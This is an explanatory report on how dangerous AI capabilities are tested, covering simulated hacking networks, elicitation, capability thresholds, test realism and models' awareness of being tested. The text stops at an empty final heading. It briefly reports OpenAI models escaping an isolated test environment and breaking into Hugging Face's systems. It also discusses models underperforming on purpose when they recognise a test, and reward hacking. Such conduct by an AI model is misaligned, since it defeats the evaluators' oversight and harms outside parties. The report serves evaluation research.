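# Realistic test environments for dangerous AI capabilities: how they are built, what they cost and who pays

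## What a dangerous capability test is and why its setting matters

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, regardless of whether it would do it. AI developers test their most advanced models during training and before release, and governments and outside organisations run their own tests. The tests usually cover hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to speed up AI research or to work for long stretches without human direction. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

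Dangerous capability tests differ from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a criminal. He also separates dangerous capabilities from impressive ones. A capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that writes fluent propaganda doesn't remove the propagandist's need for an audience that will believe it.

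### The parts of a test

A dangerous capability test might measure whether an AI agent could take over a company's network. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, step by step, to pursue a goal. In a hacking test, the main tool is a command line. The model writes a command, a machine runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This can continue for many hours if needed.

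Evaluators cannot let such an agent attack a real company, so they build an imitation. The most recent prominent example comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines built so that attacking it resembles attacking a real organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for corporate, management and research work. Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for the network.

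The test environment is everything the agent can observe and act on during the test, plus the scorer, which is the set of rules that turns events into a result. In Zero Energy, an agent succeeded if it recovered the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the Administrator account for the research systems.

The result also depends on how hard the evaluators try. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through tools, prompts, training or more computing. Evaluators often start by switching off the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. AISI, for example, disabled the cyber safeguards of the models it ran on Zero Energy. The amount of computing also affects the result. In April 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate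 network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, notes that the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

Evaluators interpret a score by comparing it with a human baseline, the measured performance of skilled people on the same task. The baseline shows how hard the task is and that people can do it, which is important when an agent fails. AISI's figure of 20 hours of human work for The Last Ones is an estimate, which makes it a weaker basis for comparison than a measurement.

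### From a score to a decision

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has committed to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each kind of severe harm it tracks, where "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. It says it will halt further development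 of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that indicates a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can also run what it calls deep dives, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the results, rather than relying on a single score, and recommends which level applies. The company's leadership makes the decision.

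OpenAI followed this procedure with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In later expert-led trials, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying machine, and another that turned an ordinary user account into full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. GPT-6 Cyber, a later model with the same rating, went only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6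 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

In August, OpenAI acted on a doubt, more than three weeks before it had what it considered proof. That is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a test can rule out so little. But the company also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the outcome, and it can change the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August. Google DeepMind (2025) has a comparable scheme of "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

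### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it finished. These results show that both models can take over a network of this kind.

The qualifier "of this kind" matters because an error in a router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines, so the runs are poor evidence of whether they could break in from outside. The range also had automated protection but no security staff to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably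 break into any hardened organisation. A success can also mislead if the model has already seen material from the test. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspected that this had happened, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws to check.

Failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had too little computing power, the wrong tools or an unrelated obstacle in its way. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the technology that runs physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later version of the model cleared both ranges.

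In that case the model had changed between the tests. An older case isolates the effect of elicitation, because the model stayed the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original result had understated what the model could do on the benchmark by a factor of twenty.

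Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. Developers largely agree. In its framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and AISI described its Zero Energy results in similar terms.

### The assumptions behind a negative result

Developers nonetheless need to conclude from some of a model's failures that it is safe to release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes the standard procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and restrict the model if it can. If it cannot, they presume that it is safe, which is justified only if each step was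 sound.

A failed run is evidence about a model's skill only if the testers made an adequate effort to draw that skill out, a process called elicitation. Too little time can be enough to make elicitation inadequate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before release. A voluntary standard in the field states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

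Evaluators want to conclude from a model's failure at a proxy task that it could not do the real harm. This follows only if every system able to do the harm could also do the task. Cooling Tower breaks this rule in a small way, because an attacker who already had access to the industrial equipment would not need the office-network skills that the model's attempts failed on.

Lastly, the list of possible harms has to be complete, because a model that fails every task on it may still be capable of something no one thought to include. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their isolated environment, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation's designers had evidently not planned for this route.

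Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions are easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by an AI system acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker would, and they can give themselves an advantage, such as using a version without safety training. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model. An autonomous system is harder to evaluate because it might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out, or recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify assuming full elicitation in that case.

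The usual way to predict whether future models will be dangerous is to watch for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This fails if the dangerous skill does not depend on the precursor, or if both appear between one round of tests and the next. Even specialists can forecast badly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

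Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should make developers state and justify their assumptions, and should stop development where the justification is inadequate. Even if their analysis is right, a model's failure on a test can still be evidence about its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved Zero Energy. AISI had not planted a route through the network, so it had no guarantee that an agent could find one. If no model had solved it, Sol's failure would have been almost uninformative. Once two other models succeeded, Sol's failures became fairly good evidence that it is worse at hacking than they are, though they set no upper limit on what it might do with better tools. The strength of the evidence from a failure therefore depends on how closely the test setting matched the real one and how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed.

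### A question, a puzzle and a network

Evaluators can test the same capability in very different settings. The cheapest is a written question, such as how an intruder with one employee's password might gain an administrator's rights. A correct answer shows that the model knows a method, but not whether it could carry it out when a command fails or a machine has an unexpected configuration. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since an agent with a terminal can look things up and experiment.

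A capture-the-flag task is a small hacking puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. The agent has to make something work on a live system, so success shows a practical skill. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Yet the same version completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts. A puzzle tests a single skill, whereas an intruder in a real network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines and keep track of them for hours. Puzzles are still useful for screening weak models, because a model that consistently fails easy ones is unlikely to take over a network, though the same doubts about elicitation apply.

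A test in a full range can show that a model is able to carry out the takeover itself, at least against defences like those in the range. It is also the only one of these settings where failure is meaningful evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model has room to plan, persist and recover from mistakes.

The range is an example of a non-linguistic test, meaning one that evaluators score by a change in a network, a laboratory, a screen, an object or a person's conduct, and not by grading text. The agent in Zero Energy works by writing, and the hash it recovers is text, but the hash counts because the agent had to gain control of a system to get it. In biology, the two ways of scoring can give very different results. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people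 who had only the internet. In another trial, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work. The models in that trial date from mid-2025 and the tasks were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but grading a written protocol is a poor substitute for watching someone try to carry it out.

Several kinds of organisation build these tests. Developers make many of their own and report the results in a system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a model at release. Government institutes such as AISI build others, sometimes with contractors; the American security company SpecterOps helped with Zero Energy. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models but are separate from the developer. Some are nonprofits, such as SecureBio and METR, which is known for measuring how long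 a task an agent can complete on its own. Others are commercial firms, such as Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the firm's hacking challenges led the model to previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Third-party evaluators are not always independent of developers, since many rely on them for access to models and some for money.

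## What makes a test environment realistic

A test environment is realistic to the degree that it shares the features that determine success or failure in the real setting. In a simulated company, the version of Windows on the servers matters because an exploit may work on one version and fail on another. The company's name makes no difference to the exploit, though an implausible name might reveal to the model that it is being tested.

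Leaving out a feature can distort a result in either direction. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) uses NSG, an abstract network simulator, with a scenario of 11 machines on four networks. At each step the agent sees what it has discovered so far and picks from a list of actions that those discoveries make possible. It can therefore succeed without writing a working exploit, which makes it look more capable than it is. The list can also make a strong agent look weak, because it excludes attacks the designers didn't think of, such as one that uses the kind of unknown flaw GPT-6 Astra found in Irregular's challenges.

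### The parts of realism

Realism has at least eight parts. The table defines each part and gives one case where leaving it out makes an agent look more capable than it is and one where it makes the agent look less capable.

| Part of realism | Too capable without it | Too weak without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful technical components:** software and machines behave as real ones do | An exploit succeeds because the simulator marks it as a success, though it would crash on a real server | The agent cannot exploit flaws in real software that the designers didn't know about |
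| **Size and clutter:** the environment contains many machines, files and leads that don't matter | The only password file on the machine is the one the agent needs | The network lacks the forgotten accounts and neglected machines that help real intruders |
| **Freedom of action:** the agent can try anything a real attacker could | A menu of moves shows the agent which attacks are possible | The agent cannot search the web or write its own tools |
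| **Opposition:** defenders notice and respond | A noisy attack succeeds because nobody is watching the alarms | The agent cannot steal the password of an administrator who logs in to investigate |
| **Lasting consequences:** earlier actions change what happens later | The agent guesses passwords endlessly without locking the account | A reset wipes out a back door that the agent could have used a week later |
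| **Length:** the task takes as long as the real one | The task ends before the agent loses track of what it has found | A time limit stops an agent that is still making progress |
| **Other people:** people whose conduct affects the outcome take part | Nobody gives the agent misleading or conflicting requests | The agent cannot trick an employee into revealing a password |
| **Vague or changing goals:** the agent has to work out what to pursue | The instructions name the exact file to steal | The scorer rejects an agent that steals different but equally damaging data |

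Test designers often leave out other people and vague goals, since both make a result hard to score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most AI tests are self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks can overstate what AI can do, because precisely specified tasks are easy to optimise for. They can also understate it, because testers run them on small budgets and over short periods. The paper proposes long, messy tasks in the real world, which researchers judge by studying a few runs closely. In the team's first such test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish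 it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention.

### What ordinary hazards do to a clean test

A clean environment contains little beyond what the task needs. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how much agents depend on this. They took 618 everyday tasks from AppWorld, a sandbox of nine simulated apps, and built several versions of each. The user's request and the correct outcome stayed the same, but the surroundings could contain up to four hazards:

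- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a different password from the one the user chose.
- A record contains planted text that tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message suggests making a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present. When each hazard was added on its own, the average model lost 42.2% of its clean successes to requests from other people, 21.8% to ambiguous errors, 19.3% to the out-of-scope apps and 9.7% to planted text.

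Clean scores were also a poor guide to which models would hold up best. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4% to 27.5%, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 90.8% to 72.5%, the best result of any model.

The losses overlap because different hazards often cause failures on the same tasks. When tested one at a time, the hazards lowered the score by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they lowered it by only 38.2. Evaluators therefore can't estimate real-world performance by taking the score from a clean environment and subtracting a fixed penalty for each feature that environment lacks.

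These numbers don't apply directly to hacking or biology, because the tasks were everyday office and household chores and the results depended on how Lia and Dipta built the hazards. Planted text turned 3.6% of successes into failures when it arrived in an email and 24.3% when it arrived in a text message. Some agents also failed because they obeyed the wrong person rather than because they lacked the skill to do the job.

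Ambiguous errors are probably the most relevant hazard for a hacking agent, since an intruder often can't tell whether a command took effect. Yet they barely affected two of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 96.2% with these errors and 96.6% without them, and Astra's score didn't fall at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 92.5% to 79.1%. A hacking test without such errors may therefore overstate some models' abilities much more than others'.

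### Retries and lasting consequences

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stateful environments, which an attacker's actions permanently change, from non-stateful ones, where the attacker can always return to the starting point. A login page is stateful because a few wrong passwords may lock the account, while a stolen file of password hashes is non-stateful because the attacker can keep guessing for as long as they like.

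The difference matters because even a small chance of success grows quickly with repetition. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 10% chance on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The researchers, most of them at Princeton, ran an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high school students. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 58%. They then asked how much an attacker with no outside help could improve the agent using eight hours on an H100 chip, which costs less than $36.

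In the non-stateful setting, performance improved by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which implies a success rate above 80%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt worked best. In the stateful setting, the attacker gets one try and has to improve the agent beforehand, for instance by training it on its own successful runs. Wei and colleagues found that this preparation takes more computing, so a small computing budget yields less improvement.

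The experiment didn't include a network that keeps track of what an agent has done. Instead, it represented the stateful setting by counting only one attempt, so no account locked and no defender responded. It therefore measures the value of retries, but not how well an agent recovers after raising an alarm. The model and puzzles are also old and easy by the standards of late 2026.

Even so, the comparison shows why testers need to report how many attempts the agent had. Counting the best of many attempts exaggerates the danger to a live network where the first failure alerts the defenders. But an attacker who can copy the target's software can practise on it offline, so a result from a single attempt understates the danger in that case.

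### Accurate environments and convincing ones

Evaluators want realistic test environments so that their results carry over to the real world and so that they avoid evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. An environment can achieve either aim without the other.

An exploit that works on a test network of real Windows servers will also work on the same software elsewhere, even if the evaluator has told the agent that it is being tested.

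Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, can produce a believable scenario with no real system behind it. It uses one AI model to invent the scenario and write the output of every command that the tested model runs. A good enough simulation might convince the tested model that it had broken into a bank, but this would not be evidence of hacking skill, because no server ran the exploit.

Evaluation awareness can distort results in ways other than deliberate underperformance. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model in a capability test might cheat by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test. In an alignment test, it might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it believes its actions have no consequences.

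### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

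The results depend on which question the model is asked. On transcripts from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "test" about 60% of the time to one question and at least 95% of the time to another. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't check.

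*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the internal signals of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It achieved an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. A model can therefore contain information about whether it is being tested without mentioning it, though this doesn't prove that it uses the information.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several kinds of clue that can reveal to a model that it is being tested: stiff formatting such as multiple-choice questions, tasks the model remembers from its training data, and context that suggests someone is probing a particular ability. As the title indicates, larger models rely more on context, so fixing the format will probably become less useful over time.

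A model may realise it is being tested because of the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes this from awareness caused by an unconvincing environment, and suggests that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable. Many tests involve high-stakes situations in which nobody yet uses AI models, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious. This applies strongly to dangerous capability tests, since a request to take over a corporate network looks like a test however lifelike the network is.

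### Attempts to make tests more convincing

Researchers often measure progress with the realism win rate. They show a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test, so 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average win rate, a measure of the audits' realism, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audits tested for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring without doing the task properly. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so a test can become much more realistic without its result changing much.

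*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used extra computing at every step of the simulation. The auditing model drafted several versions of its next move. Copies of the tested model then criticised the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. Win rates rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

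These gains were expensive. For a similar cost, an ordinary audit could run for 235 turns instead of 30, and the longer audits drew out more worrying behaviour than the realistic ones. The realistic audits also tended to drift from what they were supposed to test. Separately, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code, which raised the figure on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

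More natural wording isn't enough to make a test realistic either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make the user messages in Petri audits more natural. Individual messages became harder to distinguish from real ones, but whole audits did not, because the structure of the story and its harmful content still showed that they were tests.

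OpenAI has had more success by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that its simulated deployments came far closer to real traffic than handmade tests did. In traditional alignment tests, signs of awareness in GPT-5.2 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real use. This approach is less suited to testing dangerous capabilities, because ordinary traffic should contain few examples of people attacking a power company.

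It remains unclear how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys the research and finds conflicting results. In some experiments, raising or lowering a model's awareness changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing explicit thoughts about being in a test had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

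Most of this evidence comes from alignment tests, where a model might have a motive to look good. In a capability test, awareness of being tested matters mainly if the model cheats or hides what it can do. Until there is better evidence that models often do either, evaluators will usually gain more from accurate servers and defenders than from convincing emails.

### When an easier test is better

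More realism isn't always useful. Evaluators who want to rule out a danger can make a test easier than the real task. Suppose an agent starts inside a network with an employee's password, no defenders and unlimited retries, and still can't take over the network. It would be very unlikely to succeed against a defended network, so the evaluators don't need to build one.

This reasoning works only if every simplification helps the agent. Luca Righetti, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes an early biology test that put the models at a disadvantage. The startup Future House asked models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and they performed well below PhD researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models could not, so the models' poor results were weak evidence about what they could do with a web search.

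Simple tests are also easier to repeat and score. A program checked the outcome of each of the 202,290 runs that Lia and Dipta analysed, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' App Store test was a single case that people had to interpret. Results from a small number of long tasks can be unstable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

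Other industries make the same trade-off. *Testbed evals* gives the example of aerospace engineers, who test components in chambers that reproduce the pressure and temperature of space because launching a rocket is expensive. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model might try to look safe, which a rocket part cannot do.

### Working backward from an ideal test

Righetti accepts that it is reassuring when models fail easy tests, but he worries about what happens when they pass. A model that knows a lot of virology may still be unable to adapt a protocol, and one that can fix an expert's protocol may be unable to teach a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Each time a model passes, developers can reasonably say that the test was easier than building a weapon, and evaluators have to design a harder test. If models improve quickly, they may pass every existing test before anyone has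 strong enough evidence to justify a costly response such as pausing development.

He proposes starting with a test that would settle the matter and working backward. He imagines a large randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage. They would have to find a protocol, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills themselves, and would receive a large reward if they succeeded.

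The grants alone would cost $5 million for 100 participants, and the developer might release a stronger model before the trial ended. Righetti concedes that this exact test may be too impractical or unethical to run. He suggests changes such as using a defective virus under expert supervision and giving the most dangerous steps to a trusted team. He also admits that people would disagree about whether a 5% success rate should cause alarm or whether it would take 50%.

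Waiting for the test to become cheaper is also a problem, because by the time a capability is cheap to test, many people can afford to use it. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year.

Evaluators who can't afford the ideal test can still use Righetti's approach by simplifying that test. They can remove the features that make the task harder for the agent, such as defenders and clutter, and keep those that help it, such as tools, time and the freedom to improvise. Failure on this easier test is good evidence that the agent would fail the full test too. If the agent succeeds, evaluators can restore the obstacles, starting with the one most likely to stop it.

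## Simulated networks for hacking tests and how they are contained

AISI started with easy hacking tests and added harder ones as models caught up, which is the order that worries Righetti. In 2023 it questioned models in chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk given while the institute was still developing its ranges, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) explained why capture-the-flag tasks were no longer enough.

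### What the puzzles left out

Capture-the-flag tasks suited AISI because it often had only a short time with a model before release, and a program can grade a puzzle instantly. Public hacking competitions also provide a free human baseline, since hundreds of people may have tried each puzzle. But players publish their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. AISI also commissioned private puzzles, which avoid this problem but need their own human baseline.

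Ghanem's main complaint was that the puzzles looked little like the networks criminals attack. Almost all the puzzles ran on Linux servers, whereas a company network also contains Windows machines and other systems that take different skills to attack. A typical puzzle consisted of a few containers, which run programs in isolation but share the core of the host machine's operating system. A flat network connected them, in which every machine could reach every other, so an agent could quickly map it.

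There were also hardly any false leads. An intruder in a real company has to explore a great deal and may spend hours on a weakness that goes nowhere. Competition organisers leave this out because it would bore players. Ghanem thinks evaluators can learn a lot from it, since tedious exploration is probably one of the main obstacles for a real attacker.

Few puzzles included defensive monitoring, software that watches a network for signs of an attack. Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether an agent could avoid such software.

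The score was also all or nothing, so an agent that failed only at the last obstacle got the same zero as one that made no progress. AISI could recover some of the lost information by adding checkpoints, or by having people or other models read the logs to see where an agent got stuck.

Designers could fix any one of these faults within a puzzle, for example by adding decoy machines. Fixing all of them would mean building a network, so AISI looked at existing cyber ranges. Some suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which struggled with different things than agents based on language models do. Most of the others were built to teach people, so they usually demonstrated one vulnerability and gave the student few other things to try, whereas an attack on a company is much more open-ended.

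Since Ghanem's talk, SpecterOps, the American security company that works with AISI, has started advertising dozens of ready-made ranges for testing AI. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the ranges reproduce attacks that the company's staff have carried out in clients' networks, and each range has a known solution.

### How AISI builds a range

The work starts with powerful physical servers. Each runs a hypervisor, software that lets one computer host many virtual machines. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system, so one server can host Windows desktops, Linux servers and other systems at once. When Ghanem spoke, his team was trying out Proxmox, a platform for running virtual machines, and Vagrant, a tool for setting them up.

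AISI had considered keeping its containers and adding software to imitate firewalls between them. It decided against this because hosting operating systems other than Linux and running realistic monitoring would still have been difficult. Virtual machines also let AISI install old, vulnerable software fairly safely.

This method later caused a problem in Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly with virtual machines nested inside one another. This made the network somewhat easier to attack than a physical network with the same settings.

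Once the machines are running, engineers use firewalls to divide them into segments, so an agent that controls one machine can reach only some of the others. To get further, it has to find a machine with access to the next segment, and it may have to return to an earlier segment to use something it has learned since.

The designers also leave a coherent trail of clues. Ghanem gives the example of a suspicious PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. The agent has to notice the document, work out what it refers to and remember it until it becomes useful.

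Programs that generate ranges automatically tend to leave out this trail. They create routes through the network by combining weaknesses from an existing collection. Each weakness works, but a document on one machine won't describe another machine unless someone has planned the network as a whole. Without those connections, an agent can treat each machine as a separate puzzle, which AISI wanted to get away from.

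Monitoring tools go where a real company would put them, so that evaluators can record whether the agent's actions would have raised an alarm. Defenders can also use the logs to learn what an attack by an AI agent looks like.

The last component is the scorer. Besides checking for a hidden string, it can count the steps an agent completes and check whether the attack had its intended effect, such as sending confidential data out of an office network or changing the behavior of an emulated industrial controller. Irregular uses a more elaborate scheme in *CyScenarioBench*, where attack trees record what each step of an operation depends on. Irregular found that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

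In AISI's ranges, the agent started with access to the simulated network. Ghanem said that attackers have many ways to get initial access, and that his team wanted to know what an agent could do once it had it. The ranges also contained no simulated employees for the agent to trick.

Few engineers know how to set up and monitor a realistic company network, and most of those who do are busy defending real ones, which Ghanem thinks is probably a good thing. Even a company's security team often lacks an accurate copy of its own systems to practise on, because the engineers would rather spend their time on defence than on keeping the copy up to date. Even with help from SpecterOps, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget.

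### The results on The Last Ones

The Last Ones was the first of AISI's ranges that a model completed. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes it as a network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts inside the network with no credentials and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and analyse unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the range's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got.

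The full budget of 100 million tokens doesn't fit in a model's context window, so the software running the agent periodically condenses the record of the run so far.

The table gives results for five models. The April figures come from AISI, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder, and the July figures come from AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

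| Model | Date of result | Complete runs | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | about 22 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 steps |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 steps |

The strongest models soon did better. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs in May, according to Blake Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), a blog post that collects AISI's published results. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI.

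Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in April could easily have been luck.

Most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs. If each of those counts as 32 steps, its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. The cause of a stalled run is also unclear. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a plan for that long.

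A model can look closer to the frontier on short tasks than on a range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On the range The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Still, the results suggest that short tasks alone would have overstated how close these models were to the frontier.

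### What an attempt costs

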